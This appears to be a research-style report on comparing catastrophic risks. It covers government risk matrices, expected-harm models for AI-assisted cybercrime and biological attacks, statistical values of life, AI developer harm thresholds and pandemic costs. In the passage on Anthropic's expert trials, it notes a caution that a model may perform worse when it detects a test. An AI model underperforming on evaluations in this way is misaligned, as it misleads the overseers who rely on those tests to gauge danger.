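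The ranges for neighbouring levels overlap. A medium CBRN attack is at level 3, one below the pandemic, and has a yearly chance of 0.5–2.5%. If the true figures were 2% for the attack and 1.5% for the pandemic, the attack would be more likely, but the chart would show the pandemic as more likely.

The conversion assumes a constant yearly chance, which is a strong assumption for attacks. Officials estimate the likelihood of an attack by weighing what attackers want to do, what they can do and how vulnerable the targets are. All of these can change, and attackers, unlike storms, respond to defences and look for the weakest ones. Converting a two-year figure to one year is fairly safe, but extending it to five years would require guessing about attackers who may not exist yet, possibly using AI tools that nobody has built.

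In 2015, the UK government assessed the likelihood of both attacks and hazards over five years. It put them on separate charts and warned that the likelihood scales were not directly comparable, because its judgements about attacks were more subjective. Later editions of its assessment put everything on one chart to allow a "like-for-like comparison", but the periods for attacks and hazards now differ. The government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which covers only health threats, uses a five-year period.

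### Separate columns in the United States

In 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security set out to compare attacks numerically with natural disasters and accidents. It estimated how often each event might happen and how much harm it would do. The unclassified *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015) has six separate measures of harm: deaths, injuries and illness, direct economic loss, social displacement (people forced from their homes), psychological distress and environmental damage. The department didn't combine these into one grade.

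With six columns, an 840,000-death pandemic and a regional water failure would always look different because the table would show their death tolls. But one risk can rank above another in some columns and below it in others. To judge whether a pandemic or a flood deserves more money, a reader then has to decide how much each column matters, which the British method settles in advance.

The shading of the American comparison table affects what readers notice. The original version used linear shading, which darkens each cell in proportion to the size of the risk, so a few huge risks stand out and the rest look almost blank. The 2015 version moved that table to an appendix and used logarithmic shading, in which each tenfold increase in risk adds the same amount of darkness. This makes medium-sized risks visible, but it makes the largest ones look less exceptional than they are.

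There is no public comparison of biological and cyber harm, for reasons that differ between the two. According to the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a later working draft, the figures for CBRN attacks came from the department's Integrated Terrorism Risk Assessment, which supplied likelihoods, deaths, illnesses and economic losses for five types of attack. Nearly all of those figures are classified. The department also withheld the overall comparison between attacks and other disasters, which the unclassified edition warns leaves an incomplete picture of national risk.

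The department assessed cyber events qualitatively and didn't calculate comparable numbers for them, according to the *Strategic National Risk Assessment*. It looked five years ahead at events large enough to attract national attention, and excluded espionage and small everyday attacks. Those small attacks account for most of the cyber harm in Anterola and colleagues' model, so such an assessment would miss most of the yearly loss even if it used numbers.

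The department called all its findings provisional, and its methods had not undergone formal review. It gave low, best and high estimates for each harm, but the low estimates of deaths and economic loss may come from different versions of the event, so together they don't necessarily describe one mild disaster.

### Francs in Switzerland

Switzerland's national risk analysis expresses damage in francs, which allows a single ranking with no upper limit. Every extra death adds to the total, so a scale like this would separate the British pandemic from the British water failure. It also requires putting a price on each death, which is open to dispute.

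In this case, though, the dispute would hardly matter. If the water failure costs £10 billion, roughly where level 5 starts, the pandemic's 840,000 deaths alone make it worse unless a life is valued at less than about £12,000. That is far below the £10 million per death implied at the start of level 5. Closer pairs are harder to rank. If a chemical attack kills 200 people and a cyberattack costs £1 billion, the two are equally bad when a life is valued at £5 million, so a modest change in that value determines which ranks as worse.

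## Can expected harm be calculated for each domain?

Governments usually judge the likelihood and impact of a disaster as a whole. For attacks that AI might assist, some researchers instead calculate expected harm from its parts. Using this approach for cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a highly capable AI model would add about $67.9 billion a year to global losses, though they call their inputs illustrative. They set up the same calculation for biological attacks but found too little evidence to estimate the inputs.

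### How the calculation works

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that AI companies mostly asked whether a model's abilities could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely such harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because criminals may never get access to the model or society may improve its defences. They recommended using a risk model, which maps abilities to harm.

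Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure for putting numbers into a risk model. As Anterola and colleagues describe it, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a means of attack.
2. Build a risk model for each scenario.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Pick indicators, such as test scores, that track the relevant AI abilities.
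5. Estimate how much AI changes the inputs to the risk model.
6. Combine the results into an overall estimate.

For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues divide the world's attacks into ten pathways, each a type of attack by a type of attacker. The pathway with the most attempts is phishing and account theft:

- Without AI: 80 million attempts a year × 10% success × $10,000 per success = $80 billion
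- Extra attempts due to AI: 16 million a year × 12% success × $10,000 per success = $19.2 billion

The general formula for a pathway subtracts the harm without AI from the harm with it:

AI contribution = (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁) − (*N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)

As before, *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance of success and *h* is the harm per success. The subscript 1 refers to the world with AI and 0 to the world without it. The total is the sum of the contributions from all ten pathways.

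In their worked figures, Anterola and colleagues apply this formula more narrowly, using the 12% success rate only for the 16 million extra attempts. They keep the success rate for the original 80 million at 10%, which assumes that established criminals don't use AI. If all 96 million attempts succeeded 12% of the time, phishing losses would reach $115.2 billion, and the AI contribution would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. Making the same change on all six pathways where they expect AI to raise success rates would increase the total from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

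### Where the $500 billion baseline comes from

The extra harm is a percentage increase on existing losses, so every dollar figure depends on how much cybercrime already costs. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examined 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Its own estimate is about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That total consists of about $200 billion in losses to businesses and other organisations, $200 billion in losses to individuals and $100 billion in spending on prevention.

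The business figure starts from a British government survey of 2,180 businesses. In the survey, 43% reported a breach or attack in the previous year, and 16% of those suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost files. The worst incident cost each affected business £8,260 on average. Spread over all businesses, including the unaffected ones, that comes to about $726 each. Lukosiute and colleagues then scale it up:

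- × 3, to add the year's other incidents to the worst one
- × 1.4 million, the number of British businesses with employees
- × 1.8, to add the public sector
- × 32, to go from the British economy to the world economy

The result is nearly $180 billion, which Lukosiute and colleagues round to $200 billion. The first multiplier is a guess. The average business that reported a breach had about 20 attacks in the year, and nobody knows what the 19 besides the worst one cost. If they cost nothing, the global figure falls to about $60 billion. If each cost as much as the worst, it rises to about $1.2 trillion. The researchers think the true figure is nearer the lower end, because a few bad incidents probably cause most of the damage. The survey's organisers caution against extrapolating from its cost data. Fewer than 80 large businesses supplied any, so including or missing one giant employer could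 shift the average.

The estimate for individuals starts with a 2020 survey in which Breen and colleagues asked roughly 10,000 American adults about six kinds of online crime. The average loss was $49 per adult, counting people who lost nothing. Lukosiute and colleagues adjust this for inflation, assume that the six crimes make up 30% of all online crime against individuals, and scale up to the world economy, which gives about $207 billion. But they also report that the share had fallen to 14% by 2024, as other kinds of fraud grew. Using 14% instead would raise individual losses to about $445 billion and the overall total to roughly $745 billion, which is still within their interval.

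The prevention figure comes from market research firms, which estimate yearly cybersecurity spending at very roughly $200 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues count only half of this, because they assume the other half pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes.

They considered two better-known sources and trusted both less. Americans and others reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. If victims report only 10% of losses, and the rest of the world loses money in proportion to its economy, the global total is about $631 billion. If victims report 90%, the total is about $70 billion. Economic models that the RAND Corporation published in 2018 gave totals from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion. The highest figure would be about 22% of the world's economic output. RAND was estimating potential losses from attacks, which are much larger than actual losses.

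Victim surveys are the best of these sources because a random sample doesn't depend on who files a complaint. The $500 billion figure is still safest to treat as an order-of-magnitude estimate. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the research received extensive feedback but no formal peer review. The total also leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, harm to national security and deaths. If an attack closes a hospital and patients die, the total includes only costs such as repairs and ransom payments.

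### What makes up the $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among their ten pathways and estimate how much AI would add to each. They use Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, as their reference model and assume that anyone could use it through a public service. The table groups the four most advanced kinds of attack together.

| Type of attack | Yearly loss without AI | Extra yearly loss with AI |
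|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | $55 billion | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large organisations | $100 billion | $12 billion |
| Data theft and extortion | $50 billion | $6 billion |
| Four kinds of advanced attack | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
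| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The first four rows are commodity crime, meaning cheap attacks that less skilled criminals repeat in large numbers. They make up 73% of the extra harm, but Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this dominance is a modelling choice. They chose the inputs for each pathway so that the losses would add up to $500 billion, and they assumed that attempts would increase by 10–20% for commodity crime but only 2–5% for advanced attacks.

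Only two rows depend on a measurement of what AI can do. For attacks on large organisations, the success rate comes from a test in which an AI model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 tries, so Anterola and colleagues assume that 60% of the extra attacks would succeed. A simulated network is a rough guide to real companies, though. When they multiply estimated success rates for the separate phases of an attack, they get 8.4%, about a seventh as much. They don't decide which figure is right. Using the lower one would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

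The estimated total is almost as large for a weaker model. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that completed the test in 2 of 10 tries, would add $55.9 billion a year by the same method. A model that never completed it would add $49.9 billion, because the estimates for commodity crime don't depend on the test score. A regulator therefore could not use these totals to tell a dangerous model from a fairly harmless one.

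Anterola and colleagues did not use the estimate of harm to set their suggested capability threshold. The threshold is any reliable completion of the full simulated attack, and they say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. That is probably wise, but Koessler and colleagues intended such estimates to be used for setting capability thresholds.

The figure for advanced attacks is small because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI mainly draws in newcomers, most of whom fail, and gives government hackers little help. This assumption may already be out of date, since OpenAI has placed a later model at its Critical cyber level.

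Their estimate of the number of attempts may also be too low. They treat extra attempts as a percentage of what human criminals already do, but one person running AI agents could launch far more than that. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month.

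### Defensive gains, access and the $1 billion line

AI also helps people find security flaws before criminals do, filter out fraudulent messages and respond to break-ins. Anterola and colleagues set these benefits at zero. The omission matters most for commodity crime, where they believe defensive AI is most mature. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if better defences cancelled half of the extra commodity crime, and to $18.25 billion if they cancelled all of it.

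Lukosiute and colleagues go further and say AI could reduce cybercrime overall. They expect the benefits to be uneven, because large companies and rich countries buy most of the protection, while small firms, hospitals and poorer countries may get less. A fall in total losses could therefore hide a rise in losses among those least able to bear them.

The estimated harm depends far more on who can use a model than on its test score. Anterola and colleagues assume that publishing a model for anyone to download and modify would double the harm, to $135.8 billion a year, and that limiting it to vetted customers would cut the harm to $0.32 billion. They guessed these multipliers without any measurements. To keep the extra harm below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service allows, and it would need an audit to show that it had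 done so.

The $1 billion threshold comes from the American state laws and is very low for a yearly total. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 0.2% rise in cybercrime would reach it, so almost any popular model that helped criminals at all would exceed it. The $67.9 billion figure is far above that threshold but well below OpenAI's, which is hundreds of billions of dollars.

The laws also count only single incidents. In the cyber model, the average successful attack costs more than $1 billion on only two of the ten pathways: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and a strategic attack on a whole country, at $10 billion. On those two pathways together, AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or one every 380 years, with an expected cost of roughly $10 million a year. With the same inputs, AI adds tens of billions of dollars in yearly losses but barely changes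 the risk that the laws describe.

The second result is no more reliable than the first. Anterola and colleagues assume that without AI, more than one successful attack a year would cause $10 billion in damage. Lukosiute and colleagues give $10 billion as a high estimate for the damage from the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak.

### Why there is no figure for biology

The formula for biological attacks is the same, with casualties in place of dollars. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of passing each of six stages, because an attacker has to pass all of them. Each probability assumes the attacker has passed the earlier stages.

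Because the chances of success at each stage are multiplied, the overall chance depends heavily on the hardest stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 90% chance at each of five stages and a 1% chance at the sixth. The overall chance is about 0.6%. If AI made the five easier stages certain, this would rise only to 1%. If AI instead raised the chance at the hardest stage from 1% to 10%, the overall chance would rise to about 5.9%. Evidence that AI helps a great deal with one stage is therefore of little use without an estimate of how hard the other stages are.

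Anterola and colleagues find no record from which to estimate any of the three inputs. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, nobody has observed how often such an attempt succeeds from start to finish, and the casualties are hypothetical. Analysts also can't check their estimates afterward. An analyst who overestimates ransomware losses may discover the mistake from the next year's ransom payments, but would have no such data to correct an error about biological attacks.

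The absence of past disasters is weak evidence that the danger is small. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 60% chance that 50 years will pass without one, so its expected harm might be enormous even though there are no past cases from which to estimate it.

The contrast with cyber is smaller in practice than in principle. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that data on cybercrime are too incomplete to reveal a gradual increase due to AI. An extra $67.9 billion would be easy to miss when the baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Researchers can check parts of the cyber calculation, such as ransom payments or losses to email fraud, but they can't currently check the total.

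Some experiments have measured whether AI helps people plan or prepare for a biological attack, but their results cannot be used in the formula. In a 2024 RAND study, Mouton and colleagues compared teams that had an AI model with teams that had only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. The researchers scored whole plans, so the study gives no probability for any individual stage. It also tested only models available at the time.

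In Anthropic's trials with experts, participants scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues caution that the trials were small, that Anthropic reported no confidence intervals and that a model may perform worse when it detects a test. A doubled score also doesn't mean that an attack is twice as likely to succeed.

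Their proposal for a future biological threshold would not produce an expected death toll either. It would trigger safeguards when AI multiplies an attempt's chance of success by a set factor, perhaps two, after allowing for uncertainty. This avoids estimating the number of attempts or casualties. But a rise from one in a million to two in a million would count the same as a rise from 5% to 10%.

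OpenAI also tracks AI that speeds up AI research. Anterola and colleagues do not use expected harm for this domain because they see no single route from faster research to a particular disaster. They instead propose a threshold based on speed, which is crossed when AI progress is at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months.

### Thresholds with probabilities attached

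A single figure such as $67.9 billion doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Anterola and colleagues postponed the step in Murray and colleagues' method that would show this, which is to give each input a range and run the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. The result would be a spread of possible totals, each with a probability.

Jackson and colleagues propose a different tool for cyber risk, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram of uncertain facts in which the probability of each depends on the facts that influence it. When new evidence changes one probability, the network updates the others.

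Here is a very small network with invented numbers. Analysts think there is a 30% chance that criminals will widely adopt a new AI tool. If they do, losses from phishing will rise by 20%, and if they don't, losses will rise by 2%. The expected rise is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%. Then police find the tool in several investigations, and the analysts raise their estimate of the chance of wide adoption to 60%, which increases the expected rise to 12.8%.

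The network also keeps the two outcomes separate, so a regulator can set a threshold for the bad one. For example, it might require the chance of a 20% rise to stay below 10%, which can't be checked from the average alone. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators in other industries usually set limits on deaths this way, using several pairs of likelihood and severity rather than a single expected value.

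Jackson and colleagues try out their approach on phishing but don't recommend a threshold. They want thresholds to be quantitative so that people can see when a model is approaching one, and they would draw the probabilities from several kinds of evidence, including capability tests and researchers' attempts to misuse a model. Combining evidence this way is better than relying on a single estimate, where such evidence exists. For biology, the inputs to a network would mostly be opinions, but the network would at least show which opinions affected the answer most.

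### Which missing inputs could experts supply?

When data are missing, researchers often use structured methods to get estimates from experts. In a Delphi study, for example, each expert gives an estimate, sees what the others said and then revises. Barrett and colleagues (2025) ran a Delphi study on AI and cybercrime, but their human panel covered only one of the nine scenarios that Anterola and colleagues list.

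Experts could help much more with some missing inputs than with others. The table draws on Anterola and colleagues' list of the evidence they need and adds judgements about what an expert panel could contribute.

| Missing input | Best evidence | What experts could add |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses by type of attack | Victim surveys, breach reports, ransom records | A stopgap until better data arrive |
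| Effect of AI on cyberattacks | Simulated attacks and real incidents | Useful estimates that later incidents can correct |
| Effect of limiting access | Independent audits of safeguards | Little, since an audit can measure it |
| Benefit of AI to defenders | Changes in losses among protected organisations | Rough ranges |
| Chance of passing each biological stage | Expert panels, with some laboratory evidence | Most of the estimate, with no attacks to check it against |
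| Number of biological attempts | Intelligence about attackers' intentions | A very wide range |
| Casualties per biological attack | Models of specific scenarios | A choice of scenarios and a range for each |

For biology, Anterola and colleagues want panels that combine specialists in biosecurity, biological weapons and biodefence. Few people have this knowledge, and they can't share all of it. A group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is working on the problem for the European Union. The panels would also have to agree on how to structure the calculation, including whether an attacker who fails at one stage could get past it another way. If so, treating the stage as a single obstacle underestimates the attacker's chance of success.

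Murray and colleagues' method can also use AI models as simulated experts. This makes it cheap to collect many estimates, but like human experts, the models have no record of attacks to learn from, and several copies of one model may repeat the same mistake.

Even a good panel might produce a range too wide to use. Suppose experts expect between 0.01 and 1 biological attempts a year, a success rate between 0.1% and 5%, and between 100 and 1 million deaths per success. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.001 expected deaths a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 50,000. The true value is unlikely to be at either extreme, since all three inputs would have to be very low or very high at once. But the average depends heavily on how much probability the experts give to the worst outcomes, which they know least about. Forecasters can estimate the overall risk directly, without estimating each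 input, but they also lack past attacks to base their estimates on.

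## How are deaths converted into money?

Economists usually convert deaths into money by multiplying them by the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, latest revision effective March 2026) now puts the American figure at $14.2 million. Other agencies use the department's figure. *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life* (Houser and Sunstein, 2024) reports that the Department of Homeland Security used it to assess regulations, although Homeland Security kept deaths and dollars in separate columns in its national risk assessment.

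If each life is valued at $14.2 million, the epidemic that kills 5,000 people costs $71 billion and ranks below the $100 billion outage. At $20 million a life the two are equally severe, and at any higher value the epidemic is worse.

### Where the $14.2 million comes from

Analysts derive the value of a statistical life from what people would pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, not from what a particular person is worth. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* gives the example of someone who would pay $1,000 to reduce her risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people each paid that, they would spend $10 million and prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in this example is $10 million. In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts instead counted the victim's lost earnings, which left out most of what a life means to family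 and friends.

People rarely buy safety on its own, so researchers mostly infer its price from wages. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for an extra $1,420 in yearly pay, they are valuing a statistical life at $14.2 million. But it is hard to separate pay for danger from pay for the job's other features, and workers may misjudge the danger. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by surveying people about what they would pay to reduce a risk, but the answers are hypothetical and often don't rise in proportion to the size of the reduction.

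The US Department of Transportation averaged nine wage studies, whose results ranged from about $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars. The average was $9.1 million, which the department has since raised for inflation and income growth. It left out six other studies, including two whose results it considered implausibly high, $21.7 million and $36.2 million. Using either of those results would rank the epidemic above the outage. The department was probably right to drop them, but judging them implausible requires some prior idea of what the answer should be.

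In 2016, the department also told analysts to repeat their calculations with a low value of $5.4 million and a high value of $13.4 million. Its central figure was then $9.6 million. Scaled up to today's central figure, the range is about $8 million to $20 million, which puts the cost of the epidemic's deaths between $40 billion and $99 billion. The outage costs more than the deaths across that whole range, though only slightly more at the high end.

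### Exchange rates implied by the thresholds

Dividing the money threshold in a definition of severe harm by its threshold for people gives a rough price per person. The table does this for the definitions used by lawmakers and AI developers, and for the "catastrophic" level in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts. The last column shows the results, which nobody who wrote these definitions has endorsed.

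| Definition | People | Money | Implied price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| xAI, for misuse | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| State laws | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, for legal compliance | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, for its own decisions | "Thousands" | "Hundreds of billions" | About $100 million |

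The figure for OpenAI's own decisions is again based on 2,000 people and $200 billion. Other readings give quite different prices, such as $40 million with 5,000 people and $200 billion.

Whether the epidemic or the outage is worse depends on which of these prices is used. At the state laws' price they are equally bad, at OpenAI's $100 million the epidemic is five times as bad, and at the survey's $100,000 the outage is 200 times as bad. At the Transportation Department's value, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, compared with a million at the survey's price.

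However, two thresholds joined by "or" need not be equally bad. An airline might have separate reasons to limit weight and size, and so charge extra for a suitcase over 23 kilograms or over 158 centimetres, without believing that a kilogram is worth about seven centimetres. Legislators can likewise want a financial threshold to catch cyberattacks that kill nobody and a casualty threshold to catch attacks that damage little property. The state laws also count serious injuries alongside deaths, so their $20 million would not be the price of a death even if the two thresholds were equally bad.

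The ratio becomes an exchange rate between deaths and money only when someone uses it to rank dangers. An analyst who needs a dollar value for a death to make that ranking would do better to choose one openly and show how the ranking changes with other values.

### Small risks and mass death

The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small risks, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in a car crash. The US Department of Transportation assumes that someone who would pay $1,000 to remove that risk would pay $2,000 to remove a risk twice as large. It warns that this proportion stops holding once the payment becomes a substantial part of the person's yearly income, so a constant value is not appropriate for much larger risks.

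A severe pandemic is a much larger risk. In the British planning scenario, half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, so the average person has a 1.25% chance of dying. At $14.2 million a life, removing that risk would be worth about $177,500 to each person, including children and people with no savings, which is more than most people could pay.

Economists could lower the value they assign to each death when the risk is large, since nobody can pay more than they have. But then each death would count for less because more people died, which seems perverse. They could instead ask how much people would have to be paid to accept the risk. But many people would refuse any sum if the chance of death were high enough, so that question may have no finite answer.

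If the same pandemic killed 100 million people worldwide, the deaths would be valued at $1,420 trillion, about 14 times the world's yearly economic output. That total still ranks the pandemic far above any plausible outage, but it is no guide to how much anyone could spend on preventing a pandemic. Guiding such spending is a large part of the reason for converting deaths into money.

### Incomes and injuries

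Richer people can pay more for safety, so the value of a statistical life tends to rise with income. The US Department of Transportation assumes that a 1% rise in real income raises the value by 1%. It uses this rule only to update its figure over time, but applying the rule between countries would put the value at $1.42 million in a country with a tenth of American income. An epidemic that killed 5,000 people there would cost $7.1 billion, a tenth as much as the same epidemic in the United States.

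The rule is uncertain. Older research that the department cites found that a 1% rise in income raised the value by 0.5–0.6%, while a newer study found 1.44%. For the poorer country, those rates give values from about $500,000 to $4 million. The department also doubts that differences between rich and poor workers at one time are a good guide to what happens as a whole population grows richer. Comparing countries requires even more extrapolation.

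Within the United States, the department avoids the problem by using one value for everyone, whatever their age or income. A global scale for AI risks should probably do the same. Otherwise, a developer could lower its estimate of harm for the same attack and the same number of deaths by assuming the victims live somewhere poor.

Official values also differ among rich countries. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, valued avoiding a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, or roughly $3 million at the time. American officials used $9.1 million for 2012. The gap was smaller in practice because British companies had to pay for a safety measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance mentions a suggestion that they might have to spend up to ten times the benefit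 where the risk was already high.

Injuries need a conversion of their own. The US Department of Transportation values each level of injury as a fraction of a death, according to how much healthy life it takes away:

| Injury | Fraction of a death | Value at $14.2 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million |
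| Critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million |

By this method, a chemical leak that seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody costs about $89 million, compared with $852 million for one that kills 60. The state laws treat the two leaks the same. The laws' term "serious injury" may include some injuries that the department classes as severe or critical, which would reduce the difference in cost but not eliminate it.

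### The $16 trillion pandemic

The best-known estimate of the total cost of a pandemic is Cutler and Summers's *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020). They forecast in October 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16.1 trillion, about 90% of a year's economic output. They assumed 625,000 deaths and valued each at $7 million, a value they considered conservative. At the Transportation Department's 2020 value of $11.6 million per death, the deaths alone would have come to $7.25 trillion instead of $4.4 trillion.

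IFP's *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022), from an American think tank, redid the calculation 18 months later. Its range of $10–22 trillion has the earlier total near its middle, but the parts are very different:

| Harm | Cutler and Summers, 2020 | IFP, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 trillion | $1.3–2.4 trillion |
| Deaths | $4.4 trillion | $3.3–6.5 trillion |
| Lasting illness | $2.6 trillion | $0.8–2.9 trillion |
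| Mental health | $1.6 trillion | $2.3–6.3 trillion |
| Lost education | Not counted | $0.8–1.7 trillion |
| Costs of relief spending | Not counted | $1.0–1.9 trillion |

The economy recovered faster than forecasters had expected, partly because the government spent so much on relief, but more people died and more became anxious or depressed than they had expected. The two totals therefore agree mostly by luck, and their agreement is only weak evidence that $16 trillion is right.

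The mental health figure shows how many small harms can add up to a large one. In *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”*, Cutler and Summers value a healthy year at $100,000 and assume that anxiety or depression reduces that value by a fifth, or $20,000, for each of 79 million people. By their figures, a year of symptoms in 350 people is as bad as one death, and the symptoms of all 79 million are as bad as about 226,000 deaths. Some readers will find this reasonable and others absurd, and more data on COVID-19 would not settle the disagreement.

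IFP also valued the deaths differently. It assigned about $500,000 to each healthy year of life lost, rather than a fixed sum to each death. It estimated 1.1–1.4 million deaths, roughly twice the earlier forecast, but because COVID-19 mostly killed older people, each death cost only about $3.0–4.6 million. At $7 million each, the same deaths would have cost $7.7–9.8 trillion. Counting life-years rates a disease that kills young people as more severe than one that kills the same number of older people.

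American officials have disagreed about whether the value of a life should depend on age. The Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value children's lives at double the adult rate, but PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that in February 2026 the agency went back to one value for all ages. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told the agency there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. Viscusi was an author of six of the nine wage studies behind the Transportation Department's figure.

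The COVID-19 estimates also show that counting harms other than deaths can matter as much as the price put on a life. In the 2020 figures, each death came with about $18.8 million of other harm. At that rate, the 5,000-death epidemic would cost about $165 billion in all, more than the outage. With the 2022 figures, the other harm is about $5.6–10.9 million per death, and the epidemic would cost roughly $99–125 billion, close to the cost of the outage. These rates may not hold for a small epidemic, which might disrupt the economy much less than COVID-19 did, or frighten people out of proportion to its death toll.

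Despite these problems, people can compare a sum of money directly with the cost of prevention, which they can't do with a count of deaths. Cutler and Summers calculated that testing 100,000 people, with contact tracing and isolation, would prevent about 14 deaths and 33 severe or critical cases. They valued preventing these at $176 million, while the tests would cost about $6 million. Even if the value of a life were a tenth of what they assumed, testing would still be worth paying for.

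### One event or a thousand

Multiplying deaths by a fixed value treats 1,000 deaths in one disaster as being as bad as 1,000 separate deaths. Many people feel that the single disaster is worse. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) examined proposals to account for this by making the social cost of an accident proportional to *N*^α, where *N* is the number of deaths. If α is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If α is 1.2, one accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as about 4,000 separate deaths, and if α is 2, it is as bad as a million.

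Regulators can express the same attitude with a frequency-fatality line, which shows how often they would tolerate accidents that kill at least a given number of people. On a graph where each step along either axis is a factor of ten, the slope of the line determines how much stricter they are about larger accidents. In this example, the regulator tolerates an accident with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years:

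| Deaths in one accident | Slope of −1 | Slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10 million years |

A slope of −1 allows accidents that kill 100–1,000 people to cause as many expected deaths per year as accidents that kill 10–100. A slope of −2 allows the larger accidents only a tenth as many.

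British regulators used a slope of −1 for chemical sites. HSE then went further and told inspectors to judge sites by expected deaths, because recent research had questioned explicit mathematical penalties for large accidents. But HSE did not entirely abandon the idea that large accidents deserve extra weight. Its *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that decisions about safety spending should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go", and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* says that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely.

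The case against a penalty is that it can lead to more deaths. With α at 1.2, a government would rather prevent one disaster that kills 1,000 people than 3,900 separate deaths, so 2,900 more people would die. This would be hard to justify to the families of those who died separately, because the penalty gives each of their deaths less weight than a death in the disaster.

The case for a penalty is that a large disaster causes problems that scattered deaths do not. Hospitals run out of beds, and essential services lose too many staff at once. Slovic and colleagues agree that accidents have effects beyond their death tolls, but conclude that no formula based on *N* alone can capture them, because much of an accident's impact depends on what people think it means for the future. An accident that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if it convinces people that worse ones are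 coming. The first biological attack planned with an AI system might have this effect even if it killed only three people, but any α above 1 would give it almost no weight.

They recommend dropping these formulas and modelling the important consequences in detail. For a scale that covers both pandemics and cyberattacks, this means counting each death equally and adding overwhelmed hospitals, lost services and public reaction as separate harms. An analyst who also set α above 1 would risk counting the same consequences twice.

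## How large have past pandemics, attacks and cyber losses been?

The worst pandemics on record killed tens of millions of people. The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed 110,000–210,000, and the worst chemical disaster killed thousands. The most expensive cyber incidents have caused billions of dollars in losses but few known deaths. A handful of huge events account for most deaths from epidemics, and perhaps for most of some kinds of cyber loss, so the average of past events is a poor guide to how bad the next one could be.

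### The largest events so far

For the three older pandemics in the table, the ranges come from Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*.

| Event | Recorded harm |
|---|---|
| Black Death, 1331–1353 | 75–200 million deaths |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million deaths |
| HIV/AIDS, to 2020 | 25–35 million deaths |
| COVID-19, 2020–2023 | 22.1 million excess deaths |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | 110,000–210,000 deaths |
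| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | About 3,800 deaths in one official count, over 15,000 in other estimates |
| Halabja gas attack, 1988 | 3,200–5,000 deaths |
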